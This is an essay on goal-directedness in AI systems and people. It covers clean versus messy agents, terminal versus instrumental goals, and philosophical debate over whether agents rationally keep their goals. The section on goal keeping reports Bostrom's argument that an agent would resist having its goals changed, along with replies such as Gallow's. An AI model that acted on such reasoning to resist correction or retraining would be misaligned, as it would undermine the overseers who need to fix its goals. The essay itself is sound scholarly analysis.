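In an ideal planner, the numbers that represent its ends are separate from the calculations that find the means, but a trained network may have no such division. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from advanced AI, calls an agent's goal-directedness "clean" if its goals are separate from the machinery that pursues them. Training could then replace one goal with another and leave the machinery unchanged. Goal-directedness is "messy" if it comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that each respond to particular situations. This makes it hard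 to tell which parts are ends, means, beliefs or abilities.

Carlsmith thinks people fall somewhere between explicit planning and acting on rules of thumb. Someone can plan how to do a task she has never seen before, and also reach for a cookie without having decided to take one. He expects training to push AI systems towards explicit planning when their tasks are varied and unfamiliar, and towards rules of thumb when they need to be fast at a narrow range of tasks. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons about every trade, though those instincts would mislead him in another market.

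Whether an agent is clean or messy affects how well it can work for an instrumental reason. Carlsmith imagines two equally able men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money but loves doing the tasks efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will hesitate to push the animals into cages and his horror will distract him. A clean agent would work as well toward a goal it held only as a means as toward one it held as an end, but a messy agent might not.

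Bob's trouble comes partly from his particular job, which goes against what he cares about. A man who wanted the wages and felt nothing about animals might do as well as Fred. Carlsmith accepts that people often perform well for instrumental reasons, and mentions spies who work for governments they despise. Unlike Bob, the student values nothing that conflicts with chemistry.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals describes minds well. He compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change because they came early and so much now depends on them. Other genes have evolved in ways that help plants pass on the chlorophyll genes, but this doesn't make the chlorophyll genes "terminal", only hard to replace. Ngo thinks values develop similarly. A person starts with a few and finds strategies that serve them, and those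 strategies become fixed and give rise to others. This is close to Allport's functional autonomy, except that Ngo wants to describe goals by how easily others can replace them, without calling any of them terminal.

Critics answer that the old distinction still predicts behavior. A woman who eats spinach only for her health will stop if she learns it does her no good, while one who loves the taste will keep eating it. Ngo's account also doesn't explain why many people never grow to love their jobs, or why someone can love an activity the first time she tries it. One reader compared goals to employees. Most employees lose their jobs when they stop being useful, but some become so established that the company begins to serve them.

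These views can be reconciled. Goals can be more or less firmly fixed, and a change of belief can still reveal which ones depend on something else. Researchers could test a trained system as they test rats, by breaking the link between an action and its result and seeing whether the system keeps taking the action.

Rewards during training can't by themselves determine whether an AI system pursues a goal as a means or for its own sake. Suppose a system is always rewarded for getting patients treated and always has to study chemistry first. One version might study as a means to treatment, while another might have come to study whether or not it helps patients. As long as studying chemistry leads to treatment, both versions behave identically and earn the same reward, so training favours neither. They differ only once chemistry stops helping. The first version would then stop studying, which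 makes a goal held as a means easier to correct. But such a goal is no safer than the end it serves, because the system could adopt any other means to that end.

### Whether an agent should keep its goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an intelligent agent with almost any end would find the same few means useful. These include staying in existence, acquiring resources, and keeping its present goals. An agent that wants paperclips will probably make fewer if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change what it wants. If Bostrom is right, designers who give a powerful system the wrong goal may have trouble correcting it.

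In 2025, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button today. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to take the means to any goal she has. They conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

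The obvious objection is that Marian is irrational today when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and pressing the button is a necessary means to it. Southan and his co-authors reply that she can never fail at a goal she has by giving it up. This reply wouldn't work if the missing means were paint, because she would still have the goal tomorrow and be unable to achieve it, but they think the goal itself is an exception. One critic answered that people are irrational when they don't take a means they know to be necessary, not when they fail, and that Marian is irrational in this way while she still has the goal.

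Other critics pointed out that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a planner makes ten paperclips a day and has a hundred days left. If it judges the whole period by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 1,000 paperclips and switching to making cakes after the first day is worth 10, so it will keep the goal. If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have that day, it might do best to adopt a very easy goal, such as wanting the sun to rise. An ideal planner of the usual kind judges every outcome by its present utilities, so the objection seems right about such a planner.

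The argument is more convincing for goals that are intentions, since a person like Carla can restore coherence by giving up an end. But someone who gives up an end has changed her mind about what to aim at, whereas Marian still wants the wall to be blue as much as ever when she walks past the button.

Gallow instead asks how likely an agent is to keep its desires if we know nothing about what they are. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between two outcomes, a and b, or change her desires and end up choosing a. She may also care whether her desires change, so there are three results to compare: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever of the first two she likes better. She will change them only if she prefers the third result to both.

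Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If we pick the three values independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so her chance of keeping her desires is two thirds. For a similar reason, Sia will tend to prefer options that leave her more choices later. If she can take only one of ten prizes, offered one a day, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

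This supports one item on Bostrom's list, but only weakly, because two in three is far from certain and Gallow doesn't estimate how often real decisions resemble this one. Giving up a goal can also be the best way to achieve it. In Soares's example, a powerful being offers to grant a goal to anyone who drops it. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources among agents with random desires. A preference for more choices isn't the same as a wish to survive, since Sia might play Russian roulette if only the survivors got to choose again. A trained system's desires are also unlikely to be random. Gallow grants that training a system for a task may well make it want to do that task, but sets this aside for the sake of argument.

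### Which human findings apply to machines

Some explanations of why the student's book stays closed would apply to any agent that met their assumptions. A program that discounted rewards hyperbolically would abandon its plans just as she does, and one that relied on stored values could keep up a habit that was no longer useful.

Other findings depend on bodies or feelings. Kappes and Oettingen attributed the effect of pleasant fantasies to a fall in bodily readiness, and Robinson and Berridge's rats were drawn to the salt lever because their bodies lacked salt. The resolution studies linked persistence to enjoyment. A language model's report that it enjoys measuring blocks would be weak evidence that it does, because the model has learned from what people write about enjoyment. Researchers can measure its persistence from its behavior, as Everitt and colleagues did when they knocked down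 a tower that a model had partly built and recorded whether the model started again.

If-then plans would have a different role in a machine. An ideal planner deliberates perfectly and without effort, so it would gain nothing from a plan that saved it from deliberating. But a system like Gemma2, which calculated the right button and then pressed another, might benefit a great deal from a fixed rule that made it press the button it had calculated.

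The effect of labelling something a means is harder to explain. It could depend on feeling, but a language model might also reproduce it after learning from text by people who neglect their prerequisites. The block experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the larger task differed from the simple one in more than its label. A cleaner test would follow Shaddy and Fishbach's design by giving a model the same measuring task twice, described once as the whole job and once as preparation for another. Both versions would require the same accuracy, and researchers would compare how many measurements the model took in each.
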